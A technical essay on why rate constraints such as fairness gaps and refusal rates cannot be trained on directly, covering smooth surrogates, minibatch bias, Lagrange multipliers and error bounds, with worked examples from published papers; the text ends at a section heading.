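# Smooth surrogates for hard constraints in safety training, and where they fall short

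## Why can a rate not be trained on directly?

Developers of machine-learning systems often have to meet requirements about rates. A bank may have to grant loans at equal rates to men and women. A company that runs a chatbot may want at most 1% of its answers to be harmful. Engineers usually train such systems by gradient descent. The algorithm computes how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the loss, a number that measures the model's errors, and then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. This doesn't work for a rate, because a rate is calculated from a count, and a small change in the parameters usually leaves the count unchanged. Engineers therefore train on a smooth stand-in for the count, but a model can satisfy the stand-in and still miss the requirement.

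### Rates and rate constraints

Take a classifier that decides on loan applications. For each application $x$ it computes a score $f(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and it grants the loan when the score reaches a threshold, here zero. An indicator is a function that equals 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not, so the decision on $x$ is the indicator $\mathbf{1}[f(x;\theta)\ge 0]$. The average of these indicators over a dataset $D$ is the rate of positive decisions:

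$$p(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x;\theta)\ge 0]$$

Two common fairness requirements follow by changing the dataset. Demographic parity is the requirement that groups receive the positive decision at equal rates. Equal opportunity is the same requirement restricted to people whose true label is positive, in this case the applicants who would repay. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the two groups, and $D_A^{+}$ and $D_B^{+}$ are their members who would repay, the formulas are

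$$p(D_A)=p(D_B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(D_A^{+})=p(D_B^{+})$$

A classifier can satisfy one of these criteria without satisfying the other. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, a classifier that makes no errors satisfies equal opportunity but misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points. In practice, people allow some slack $\kappa$ and require that $|p(D_A)-p(D_B)|\le\kappa$.

For a language model the corresponding quantity is the refusal rate, the share of prompts in a stated set $Q$ that the model declines to answer:

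$$r(Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}[\text{the answer to } q \text{ is a refusal}]$$

On harmless prompts, this formula measures over-refusal. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports over-refusal on benign requests alongside the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests. Reporting both is sensible because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the second measure.

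An answer is text with no score or threshold, so someone has to decide which answers count as refusals. For its *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), xAI used a fixed set of several thousand requests that violate its policy, in six languages, and had a separate model grade the answers. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a language model judged 7,376 answers (eight per prompt from each of two models, on 461 prompts). Ambiguous answers stayed in the denominator but did not count as refusals, which lowers the rate. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also counts a response as a refusal if it offers alternative suggestions without answering the question. Its second judge, from a different model family, agreed with the first in 95.2% of the cases it could process. "Refusal" is also used for questions that a model should decline because it lacks the information to answer them, and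 the false refusal rate in *RefusalBench* (2025) is the share of answerable questions that a model wrongly declines. Two refusal rates are comparable only if they use the same prompts, method of generating answers and judging rules.

A rate constraint is a requirement on the share of cases in which a model makes a given decision. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, define it a little more generally, as a limit on a weighted sum of positive and negative decision rates, each over a dataset of its own:

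$$\sum_k \alpha_k\,p(D_k)+\beta_k\,\bigl(1-p(D_k)\bigr)\le\kappa$$

Many requirements can be written in this form. A constraint over all customers can fix coverage, the share of positive decisions, as when a company can afford to send a printed catalogue to only 10% of its customers. A constraint over the examples whose true label is positive can set a floor on recall, the share of those examples that the classifier finds. Cotter and colleagues give the example of a free-lunch programme that must reach 95% of the neediest students. Constraints over groups can express demographic parity, equal opportunity and the American 80% rule, which requires the selection rate of one group to be at least 80% of another's. Coverage and demographic parity do not require labelled data.

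Churn, the share of decisions that change when a new model replaces an old one, is another such rate. Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016) explain why an engineer would care about it in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*. Suppose the old model is right in 70% of cases and the new one in 75%. If the two disagree only where the new model is right, 5% of decisions change, and the engineer needs about a dozen freshly labelled disagreements to establish with 95% confidence that the new model is better. If they disagree in 55% of cases, the engineer needs closer to 1,000.

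### Why the gradient is zero

Suppose five applicants have scores of 2.1, 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 and −1.4. The classifier accepts three of them, a rate of 60%. If a change in the parameters raises every score by 0.01, the classifier still accepts the same three people. The rate stays at 60% until the fourth applicant's score reaches zero, and then it jumps to 80%.

As a function of the parameters, then, the rate is a staircase. On each step its derivative is zero, and at the edge of a step it has no derivative. Gradient descent applies the update $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla$, where $\eta$ is a step size and $\nabla$ the gradient, so with a zero gradient it leaves the parameters where they are, however far the rate is from its target. Cotter and colleagues describe the gradients of rate constraints as "zero almost everywhere": the exceptions are parameter values at which some score sits exactly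 on the threshold, and training practically never lands on one. More data does not help. With a million applicants each step is a millionth high, but it is still flat. (The rate over an infinite population can have a genuine slope, because there are always some people just short of the threshold. The derivatives of the indicators in a finite sample contain no trace of it.)

The obstacle is not peculiar to fairness or safety. A classifier's error rate is also an average of indicators, and as *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) recounts, common learning algorithms minimise a different quantity for this reason and apply the threshold only afterwards. That different quantity is a surrogate, a smooth function put in place of an indicator so that gradients exist. Kumar, Narasimhan and Cotter (2021), in *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable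 Objectives*, for instance, replace the indicators inside their rates with sigmoids or a related smooth function. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

$$\mathbf{1}[z\ge 0]\;\longrightarrow\;\sigma(\tau z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau z}}$$

Here $\tau$ sets how steeply the curve rises at the threshold. With $\tau=1$, the five applicants contribute 0.89, 0.65, 0.57, 0.45 and 0.20, which average to 0.55. Raising every score by 0.01 now increases this average by about 0.002, so gradient descent has a nonzero gradient to use.

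But this slope belongs to the smooth rate, which can differ from the real one. Here the smooth rate is 55% and the real rate is 60%, so a requirement of "at most 57%" would hold for the first and fail for the second. Cotter and colleagues warn that training on relaxed constraints can restrict the model more than necessary or leave the original constraint unmet. Goh and colleagues reduce the problem by changing the classifier. They replace the indicator with a ramp that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, and their classifier accepts each applicant with probability equal to the ramp's value. The smooth rate is then the exact expected rate of the randomised classifier, but this classifier decides borderline cases at random.

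Other researchers drop rates from the constraint. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová et al., 2025) limits the difference between the groups' average losses, because a loss is continuous and a rate is piecewise constant. This gives a cleaner optimisation problem, but groups with equal average losses can still receive loans at different rates, so the loss constraint is itself a stand-in when demographic parity is the goal.

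Language models are a partial exception. When a model samples its answers at random, the probability of a refusal changes smoothly with the parameters, even though each answer counts as 0 or 1.

### Why small batches mislead

A surrogate gets rid of the staircase. It does nothing about a separate difficulty, which often gets lumped together with it.

Training on a large dataset proceeds in batches, small random samples from which the algorithm estimates the loss and its gradient. This works because the loss is an average of per-example terms, so the estimates from many batches average out to the value for the whole dataset. A single rate is also an average of per-example terms, but the absolute difference of two rates is non-decomposable, meaning that it is not such an average.

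Suppose a classifier accepts exactly half of group A and half of group B, so that the true gap is 0, and each batch contains ten people from each group. One batch might include six accepted people from A and four from B, a gap of 0.2. The next might have four and five, a gap of 0.1 in the other direction. Signed differences like these cancel over many batches, but absolute values cannot cancel, since none of them is negative. For $n$ people per group the average measured gap is

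$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\hat p_A-\hat p_B\bigr|=\binom{2n}{n}\,4^{-n}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi n}}$$

where $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$ are the acceptance rates in the batch. At $n=10$ this is about 0.18, for a classifier with no gap at all. At 100 people per group it is still 0.056, and at 1,000 it is 0.018.

The correction can also go in the wrong direction. If the true rates are 55% for group A and 50% for group B, group B will have the higher measured rate in roughly a third of such batches, and on those batches a step that shrinks the measured gap widens the true one.

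*Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) proves a general version of this result. For a broad family of distances between two groups' predictions, including the absolute gap between acceptance rates, the distance measured in a sample is on average at least as large as the true distance. The average is strictly larger when the groups' true distributions are equal and the predictions vary from person to person. The theorem covers smooth predictions as well as yes-or-no decisions, so replacing indicators with sigmoids does not remove the bias, although the bias shrinks as the outputs vary less.

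They also measured how the bias affects training. On a regression task with batches of four, a model trained with the biased estimate stopped improving after about 500 examples, at a relatively high loss; with batches of 50, it was still improving after 4,000. To fix this, they penalise a squared distance, whose bias they can calculate and remove. In the loan example, the squared gap averages 0.05 over batches when it should average 0, and subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance brings the average back to 0. With the corrected estimate, their classification results hardly depended on batch size.

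Larger batches are the simpler fix. In an experiment in *fairret* (2023), the average fairness loss over batches came close to its value on all 39,133 test examples once a batch held about 1,024. Very small batches gave a mostly meaningless loss because some groups had no members in them. The paper's experiments use batches of 4,096 to be safe. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) compares methods for demographic parity at batch sizes from 1 to 64. At a batch size of 1, none of the three older methods beat a naive baseline. The paper also introduces a method with a convergence guarantee for small batches, and with batches of four, that method nearly matched its own full-data results.

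Precision, the share of positive decisions that are correct, is non-decomposable because it is a ratio. If one batch has one positive decision, which is correct, and another has nine, one of which is correct, the average of the two precisions is 56%, but the precision over both batches together is 20%. Quantiles have a similar problem. The worst score in a batch of ten cannot exceed the worst score in the full dataset, so averaging the worst scores across batches understates the worst score in the dataset.

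Algebra can sometimes remove the difficulty. The constraint $|p(D_A)-p(D_B)|\le\kappa$ is equivalent to the pair $p(D_A)-p(D_B)\le\kappa$ and $p(D_B)-p(D_A)\le\kappa$, and batches give unbiased estimates of both differences. Cotter and colleagues similarly rewrite "precision of at least $\kappa$" as "the number of correct positive decisions minus $\kappa$ times the number of all positive decisions is at least zero", which is a sum over examples. Both rewritten constraints still contain indicators, so they still need a surrogate. Enforcing them on every batch separately is also still a poor choice, because it may restrict the model too much when batches are small, according to *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026). The method in that paper instead keeps a running total of the violation across batches.

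### Penalties, constraints and multipliers

Suppose that a usable function $g(\theta)$ measures the quantity to be limited, such as the share of harmful answers, and that $L(\theta)$ is the ordinary training loss. The most common way to combine them is to add a penalty with a fixed weight $c$, so that training minimises $L(\theta)+c\,g(\theta)$. This is easy to code, but the weight doesn't specify the level that $g$ will reach, so engineers have to find a workable value by training repeatedly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example in which no weight works. The problem is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The right answer is $x=\arcsin\epsilon$. The penalised problem has its solution at $\pi/2$ for any weight below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 for any weight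 above 1, which meets the limit but makes $\cos x$ larger than necessary. They also object that a weight is too easy to lower quietly. A language model that must give no unsafe answers can end up giving a few in exchange for some extra helpfulness, without anyone having stated that trade-off.

A constraint sets the required level directly: minimise $L(\theta)$ subject to $g(\theta)\le\kappa$. Cotter and colleagues prefer this form because the number has a fixed meaning. A requirement of 80% recall in India means the same thing whether the engineer adds one other country or a hundred, whereas the effect of a penalty weight depends on the other weights. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, add that a classifier meant to be fair is of no practical use, however accurate, unless it meets the fairness requirement. I would not apply this to every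 goal, and neither do Ramirez and colleagues, who regard a penalty as the better description of a preference with no natural cut-off.

A multiplier is a penalty weight that the training algorithm adjusts according to whether the model violates the constraint. The combined objective is the Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda)=L(\theta)+\lambda\,\bigl[g(\theta)-\kappa\bigr],\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

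with one multiplier $\lambda$ for each constraint. Training lowers $\mathcal{L}$ by changing $\theta$ and raises it by changing $\lambda$, in alternating steps:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,[g(\theta)-\kappa]\bigr)$$

If harmful answers are capped at 1% and the step size $\eta$ is 10, a measured share of 3% raises the multiplier by 0.2 per step. If the share later falls to 0.5%, the multiplier drops by 0.05 per step, and training can shift back toward the main task.

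Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalty weights with multipliers on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average to the 70% target: the 14 smallest left it at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 runs reached the target, with 84% accuracy, against 74% for the penalty that came closest. They concede that a finer search might well have found a good weight. The constrained quantity was an average probability, which is already smooth, so the experiment is evidence for multipliers over fixed weights but not evidence about indicators.

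With neural networks, the alternating steps of the multiplier method can oscillate without settling, and on the cosine example they converge only with extra damping. Kliachkin and colleagues know of no algorithm with guarantees for the general case, in which both the loss and the constraints are non-convex, non-smooth and estimated from samples. Rate constraints also need a surrogate for the update of $\theta$, because that update uses the gradient of $g$, which is zero almost everywhere. The update of $\lambda$ uses only the value of $g$, which one can get by counting. Cotter and colleagues therefore built a two-player training method that uses the real count to update $\lambda$ and the surrogate to update $\theta$.

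## How far can a smooth constraint be from the real one?

In the loan example, the sigmoid gave a rate of 55% when the real rate was 60%. The error can be much larger. Suppose a classifier scores everyone in group A at 0.001 and everyone in group B at −0.001. It accepts all of group A and none of group B, a gap of 100 percentage points, but the average sigmoids of the two groups differ by only 0.05 points. The same happens with any continuous function that replaces the indicator in both groups, because its values just above and just below the threshold are almost equal. Any useful limit on the error must therefore depend on the surrogate's shape and where the scores lie.

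### The main surrogates

Let $z$ be an applicant's score and $\phi(z)$ the surrogate for the indicator $\mathbf{1}[z\ge 0]$. The smooth acceptance rate of a group is the average of $\phi$ over its members, and the smooth version of demographic parity is

$$|\tilde p_A-\tilde p_B|\le\kappa,\qquad \tilde p_A=\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i\in A}\phi(z_i)$$

with $\tilde p_B$ defined in the same way.

The simplest choice is the linear surrogate, $\phi(z)=z$. Zafar and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as a limit on the covariance between group membership and score. If $s_i$ is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, and there are $N$ people in total, then

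$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)\,z_i=\frac{n_A n_B}{N^2}\,(\bar z_A-\bar z_B)$$

A limit on the covariance is therefore a limit on the difference between the groups' average scores. For a linear classifier this constraint is convex, so an optimiser can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one. But choosing the limit is difficult because, as Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) point out in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, it is hard to tell which covariance corresponds to a desired limit on acceptance rates. The limit's effect also depends on the group sizes. A covariance of 0.01 means a difference of 0.04 in average score if the groups are equally large, but 0.22 if they have 39,210 and 1,978 members, as in one widely used dataset of bank customers.

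The hinge surrogate, $\max(0,1+z)$, is zero for scores below −1 and then rises in a straight line without limit. The log-sigmoid, $\log(1+e^{z})$, is a rounded curve of similar shape. In a second paper, Zafar and colleagues used $\min(0,z)$, which is zero for everyone the classifier accepts and negative for everyone it rejects. People call this surrogate convex-concave because its constraint is the sum of a convex part and a concave part. This makes the constraint harder to optimise than the linear one, with no guarantee of finding the best solution.

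The remaining surrogates level off on both sides. The ramp, which Goh and colleagues used for their randomised classifier, is $\min(1,\max(0,z+\tfrac12))$. The sigmoid is again $\sigma(\tau z)$, with $\tau$ setting its sharpness. Khatti and colleagues add a smoothed step, which they obtain by rounding off the two corners of the ramp:

$$m_\mu(u)=\tfrac12\Bigl(u+\sqrt{u^2+\mu}\Bigr),\qquad \phi_\mu(z)=1-m_\mu\bigl(1-m_\mu(z+\tfrac12)\bigr)$$

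Here $m_\mu(u)$ is a smooth approximation to $\max(u,0)$, and a smaller $\mu$ gives sharper corners.

In an example with eight applicants, group A has scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and group B has scores of −1, −1, −1 and 3. The classifier accepts 75% of group A and 25% of group B, so the true gap in acceptance rates is 0.50.

| Surrogate | Range | Never below the indicator? | Group A | Group B | Gap |
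|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true rates) | 0 or 1 | – | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Linear | unbounded | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 0 upwards | yes | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0 upwards | no (yes if divided by log 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Convex-concave | 0 downwards | no | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Ramp | 0 to 1 | no | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0 to 1 | no | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
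| Sigmoid, τ = 10 | 0 to 1 | no | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Smoothed step, μ = 0.01 | −0.0025 to 1 | no | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

This classifier accepts group A at three times the rate of group B, and it satisfies the linear, log-sigmoid and convex-concave constraints perfectly.

The hinge gives the right answer only because its average happens to be 0.75 too high in both groups, so the errors cancel. If the one accepted applicant in group B had a score of 5 instead of 3, the decisions would be the same but the hinge gap would be 0.

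The ramp's exact answer also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all eight scores by ten again changes no decision, but the ramp now also gives a gap of 0, because every score lies within half a unit of the threshold, where the ramp behaves like the linear surrogate. The sigmoid with $\tau=1$ gives a gap of 0.0002. A model can thus satisfy a smooth constraint by making less confident predictions for everyone, without changing any decision. The constraint does not discourage this, though the ordinary training loss does, since it usually rewards confident correct scores.

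### What an upper bound guarantees

An upper-bound surrogate is never below the indicator, so if its average is at most 80%, the real rate on the same data is also at most 80%. This is the most direct way to guarantee a cap on a single rate, such as the share of harmful answers.

The guarantee can make the classifier stricter than necessary. Group A's acceptance rate is 75%, which would meet a cap of 80%, but its hinge average is 150%. To meet the same cap on the hinge average, the classifier would have to reject people whom the real constraint allows it to accept, or at least lower their scores.

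The guarantee also does not carry over to a gap between two groups. If $\tilde p_A$ and $\tilde p_B$ are both too high, their difference can be too high, too low or right. An upper bound on $p_A-p_B$ requires an overestimate for group A and an underestimate for group B, which is how Wu and colleagues build their constraint. For the eight applicants, the hinge overestimates group A's rate at 150%, and its mirror image, $1-\max(0,1-z)$, underestimates group B's rate at −50%. The resulting bound on the gap is 200 percentage points, which is valid but uninformative because no gap can exceed 100.

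An upper bound on the indicator can itself be bounded. A ramp shifted left until it reaches 1 exactly at the threshold never falls below the indicator and never exceeds 1. *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference* (2026) uses a smooth function of this kind to choose a policy whose outcome must reach a threshold $T$. The function equals 1 for outcomes up to $T$ and falls to 0 by $T+\epsilon$, so every policy that misses the threshold incurs the full penalty. A policy that meets the requirement by less than $\epsilon$ can also incur part of the penalty. Reducing $\epsilon$ narrows this margin but makes the function steeper.

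### Why distant scores dominate

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, give the error a name and a formula. The surrogate gap is the value of the original constraint minus the value of its surrogate for the same model. For demographic parity it is

$$(p_A-p_B)-(\tilde p_A-\tilde p_B)=\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i\in A}\bigl(\mathbf{1}[z_i\ge 0]-\phi(z_i)\bigr)-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\in B}\bigl(\mathbf{1}[z_i\ge 0]-\phi(z_i)\bigr)$$

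For the eight applicants, the surrogate gap is 0.50 with the linear surrogate and 0.38 with the plain sigmoid. Training reduces the surrogate's value, $\tilde p_A-\tilde p_B$, but nothing in the objective reduces the surrogate gap. A model can therefore have a surrogate value near zero while the surrogate gap accounts for all of its unfairness.

Each person contributes one term to this formula. With the linear surrogate, that term is $1-z$ for an accepted applicant with score $z$, so the error grows with the distance from the threshold. Someone with a score of 100 counts as much as a hundred people with a score of 1, although the bank makes one decision about each of them. In the eight-score example, the single accepted applicant in group B offsets three rejected ones. If that person's score rose from 3 to 7, the acceptance rates would still be 75% and 25%, but the linear gap would be −1,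 which looks like strong favouritism towards group B.

Yao and colleagues checked whether such scores occur in real data. They trained logistic classifiers on three standard datasets: Adult (US census records, for predicting incomes above $50,000), COMPAS (criminal defendants, for predicting reoffending) and Bank Marketing (customers, for predicting who will take out a term deposit). A box plot of distances from the decision boundary would mark 7.61% of points as outliers in Adult, 5.12% in COMPAS and 0.82% in Bank Marketing. Almost all of these outliers had received the positive decision, so there were few on the negative side that might have offset them within a group.

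They also argue that unbounded surrogates make training unstable, since a few extreme scores can greatly change the constraint's value. With a surrogate between 0 and 1, the smooth gap must lie between −1 and 1, so its variance is at most 1. This guarantee is weak, because the true gap can also range from −1 to 1, but the linear surrogate gives no such bound.

### The linear constraint does not depend on the threshold

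Many classifiers have an intercept, a constant $b$ added to every score. Raising it moves the decision boundary, so the classifier accepts more people. It also raises both groups' average scores by the same amount, so the difference between the averages doesn't change. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, prove this for the covariance constraint and for a similar constraint by Donini and colleagues.

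The eight applicants show how much this can matter:

| Added to every score | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | True gap | Linear gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 25% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Depending on the intercept, the classifier favours group A, favours group B or accepts everyone, and it satisfies the linear constraint in every case. Only the training loss determines the intercept.

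Lohaus and colleagues illustrate the problem with 600 artificial data points. They trained a linear classifier under the linear constraint and then shifted its boundary, which changed the true gap but not the relaxed one. They also mapped the true gap for every combination of slope and intercept and compared the map with those of four relaxations: the linear one, the convex-concave one and the two bounds of Wu and colleagues. None of the four matched the true gap on which classifiers were fair. The convex-concave map came closer than the linear one but still differed noticeably from the true map.

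For their linear constraint, Donini and colleagues guarantee that the true gap exceeds the linear gap by at most $\hat\Delta$. This bound is small when each group's average score is close to its average decision, with decisions coded as +1 and −1. Lohaus and colleagues object that training does not keep $\hat\Delta$ small. I find this objection decisive, because we can calculate $\hat\Delta$ only once the classifier is trained, and by then we can get the true gap directly by counting its decisions.

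### Flexible models and the Adult experiment

A flexible model can easily satisfy the linear constraint by pushing a few people's scores far up or down until the averages match, while leaving almost every decision unchanged. A simple model is less able to do this, because changing one person's score changes the scores of many others.

Lohaus and colleagues tested this on the Adult data, with men and women as the two groups. Their classifier scored each person by a weighted sum of similarities to stored examples, using a similarity function (the rbf kernel) that allows very irregular decision boundaries. They trained it on 1,000 people while varying the slack $\kappa$ in the linear fairness constraint and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model simple. Regularisation, rather than $\kappa$, turned out to be the main control on fairness. When regularisation was weak, and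 the model therefore complex, changing $\kappa$ had no visible influence on the true gap in the test data. Tightening the constraint helped only once regularisation was strong enough.

A larger comparison measured the effect with up to 10,000 training examples and ten repetitions per dataset. The table shows the average gaps on test data, first without a fairness constraint and then with the covariance constraint set to require a gap of zero. The simple model uses a linear kernel, and the flexible model uses an RBF kernel.

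| Dataset | Simple model: linear gap | Simple model: true gap | Flexible model: linear gap | Flexible model: true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.86 → 0.00 | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.52 → 0.02 | 0.21 → 0.20 |
| Dutch census | 0.59 → 0.03 | 0.17 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.07 | 0.16 → 0.13 |
| COMPAS | 0.47 → 0.01 | 0.20 → 0.03 | 0.39 → 0.24 | 0.20 → 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 3.25 → 0.09 | 0.65 → 0.15 | 2.64 → 0.22 | 0.67 → 0.45 |
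| CelebA (photographs) | 0.51 → 0.02 | 0.25 → 0.21 | 0.46 → 0.02 | 0.20 → 0.17 |

The flexible model on Adult shows most clearly how far a smooth constraint can be from the real one. The constraint almost eliminated the linear gap, even on test data, but the true gap only fell from 21 to 20 percentage points. Overfitting therefore cannot explain the difference. On COMPAS, overfitting may be part of the explanation, since the flexible model's linear gap was still 0.24 on test data.

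The successes need a second look too. On Adult, the simple model reached a true gap of zero by giving nearly everyone the same prediction, and its error rate of 24% was that of a classifier that always predicts a low income. And CelebA doesn't fit the story about complexity, because there the constraint barely helped the simple model either. (A sixth dataset, German Credit, had a gap of only 0.05 to begin with, so it is not informative.)

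The linear constraint can also exclude fair models. Lohaus and colleagues designed SearchFair to check the true gap during training, and used it to find classifiers for CelebA with a true gap of 1 or 2 percentage points. These classifiers had linear gaps of about 0.4, so a strict linear constraint would have ruled them out.

The experiment put the linear constraint at a disadvantage because the researchers picked the regularisation strength and kernel width that gave the most accurate classifier. When they instead chose the fairest of the reasonably accurate settings, the linear constraint did much better and matched SearchFair on most datasets, though it still failed for the simple model on CelebA. The researchers object that choosing settings this way makes it impossible to tell whether the constraint or the choice of settings made the classifier fair. This is a reasonable objection when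 judging the constraint as a method, but an engineer who only wants a fair classifier might not mind.

The linear constraint also loses the advantage of convexity with flexible models. In *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, Bendekgey and Sudderth study deep neural networks for images and text, and prove that some earlier surrogates degenerate when the model is non-convex.

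### A bound for bounded surrogates

If the surrogate stays between 0 and 1, no individual can change a group's smooth rate by more than one person's share. The remaining error comes from scores near the threshold, where the surrogate is far from both 0 and 1. If there are no such scores, one can bound the true gap.

Suppose that $\phi$ is at least $1-\gamma$ for everyone the classifier accepts and at most $\gamma$ for everyone it rejects, with $\gamma$ below one half. In group A, each accepted person then contributes at least $1-\gamma$ to the smooth rate, and each rejected person at least 0. In group B, each accepted person contributes at most 1 and each rejected person at most $\gamma$. Therefore

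$$\tilde p_A\ge(1-\gamma)\,p_A\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde p_B\le p_B+\gamma\,(1-p_B)$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\tilde p_A-\tilde p_B\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)(p_A-p_B)-\gamma$$

If the smooth gap is at most $\epsilon$, it follows that

$$p_A-p_B\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon+\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Swapping the groups gives the same limit in the other direction.

For the eight applicants and the plain sigmoid, the scores closest to the threshold are 1 and −1, so $\gamma=1-\sigma(1)\approx0.27$, and $\epsilon\approx0.12$. The bound is 0.53, just above the true gap of 0.50. The bound is this close because the example is nearly the worst case. The accepted members of A and the rejected members of B are as near to the threshold as the assumption allows, and the other two applicants are far from it. With $\tau=10$, $\gamma$ falls to about 0.00005, and the bound agrees with the true gap to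 three decimal places.

Khatti and colleagues give a smaller bound, $\epsilon+\gamma$, but it is wrong. For the eight applicants it comes to 0.39, while the true gap is 0.50. The example meets all the conditions of their theorem, which requires a surrogate between 0 and 1 that is symmetric about the point where it equals one half, as the sigmoid is. The error occurs where the proof replaces $\phi$ with $2\phi-1$ to rescale the surrogate from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,1]$. A value of at least $1-\gamma$ then becomes a value of at least $1-2\gamma$, but the proof keeps $1-\gamma$. Correcting this gives $\epsilon+2\gamma$, or 0.66 in the example. This bound is valid, but $(\epsilon+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ is at least as tight whenever $\epsilon+2\gamma$ is no more than 1.

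The theorem is adapted from one by Yao and colleagues, which has a different problem. Their bound for the sigmoid is $\epsilon/2+\gamma$, which is 0.33 for the eight applicants and also fails. The proof assumes that the surrogate passes through the origin and takes opposite values for opposite scores. The sigmoid equals one half at the origin, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The hyperbolic tangent meets both conditions, and its bound, 0.56 in the example, holds.

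These errors affect what can be guaranteed, but not the experiments in either paper, since both teams counted actual decisions. The abstract of *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* on the NeurIPS website describes the surrogate as a tight approximation that "ensures the trained prediction models are fair". Even the corrected theorem supports this only if the scores are far enough from the threshold, which the fairness constraint does not require.

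### How sharp should the surrogate be?

The required distance depends on the sharpness. For a sigmoid, $\gamma$ is at most 0.01 if every score satisfies

$$|z|\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 99}{\tau}\approx\frac{4.6}{\tau}$$

This is 4.6 for $\tau=1$, 0.46 for $\tau=10$ and 0.09 for $\tau=50$. A single person exactly on the threshold violates the condition at any sharpness, so in a large dataset one has to allow for exceptions. If a share $q_A$ of group A and a share $q_B$ of group B lie too close to the threshold, the argument above still works for the sigmoid. An accepted exception contributes at least one half instead of $1-\gamma$, and a rejected one at most one half instead of $\gamma$, which gives

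$$p_A-p_B\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon+\gamma+(\tfrac12-\gamma)(q_A+q_B)}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the bound is 3 percentage points without exceptions and 8 points if 5% of each group are exceptions.

Yao and colleagues prove a similar result, with the same flaw for the sigmoid, and draw two practical conclusions that still hold after the correction. First, the sharpness need not be extreme, because a few exceptions do little harm. Second, small groups need care, because twenty exceptions are 1% of the smaller group in the Bank Marketing data but only 0.05% of the larger one. Yao and colleagues recommend balancing the group sizes before training.

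A very large $\tau$ shrinks the surrogate gap, but it also makes the gradient tiny at scores away from the threshold. The slope of the sigmoid at a score $z$ is $\tau\,\sigma(\tau z)\,(1-\sigma(\tau z))$. At $z=1$ this is 0.2 for $\tau=1$, 0.0005 for $\tau=10$ and about $10^{-20}$ for $\tau=50$. Yao and colleagues warn of this effect, while Khatti and colleagues scaled their surrogates by 50 and did not find training harder with their algorithm. The data may partly explain the difference, because a steep surrogate still has a large slope for people very close to the threshold, and a real dataset usually contains some. The eight-score example contains none. A sigmoid with $\tau=50$ measures its gap of 50 percentage points almost perfectly, but the gradient is too small for gradient descent to reduce that gap.

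## When does minimising a surrogate lead to the right decisions?

The surrogate gap compares the two constraints for one trained model. A surrogate with a large gap can still be useful, because training only requires its minimum to be in the right place. For example, the logistic loss is 0.69 for a score of zero and 0.13 for a correct score of 2, so its average is a poor estimate of the error rate. But under ideal conditions, the classifier that minimises it also makes the fewest errors.

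Statisticians call a surrogate Fisher consistent if its ideal minimiser makes the same decisions as the ideal minimiser of the true objective. "Ideal" means the best of all possible functions, judged on the whole population. Calibration adds a bound: if a classifier's surrogate loss is within some distance of the minimum, its true error is within a known distance of its own minimum. (The same word also describes predicted probabilities that match observed frequencies, which is a different property.)

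### The slopes at zero

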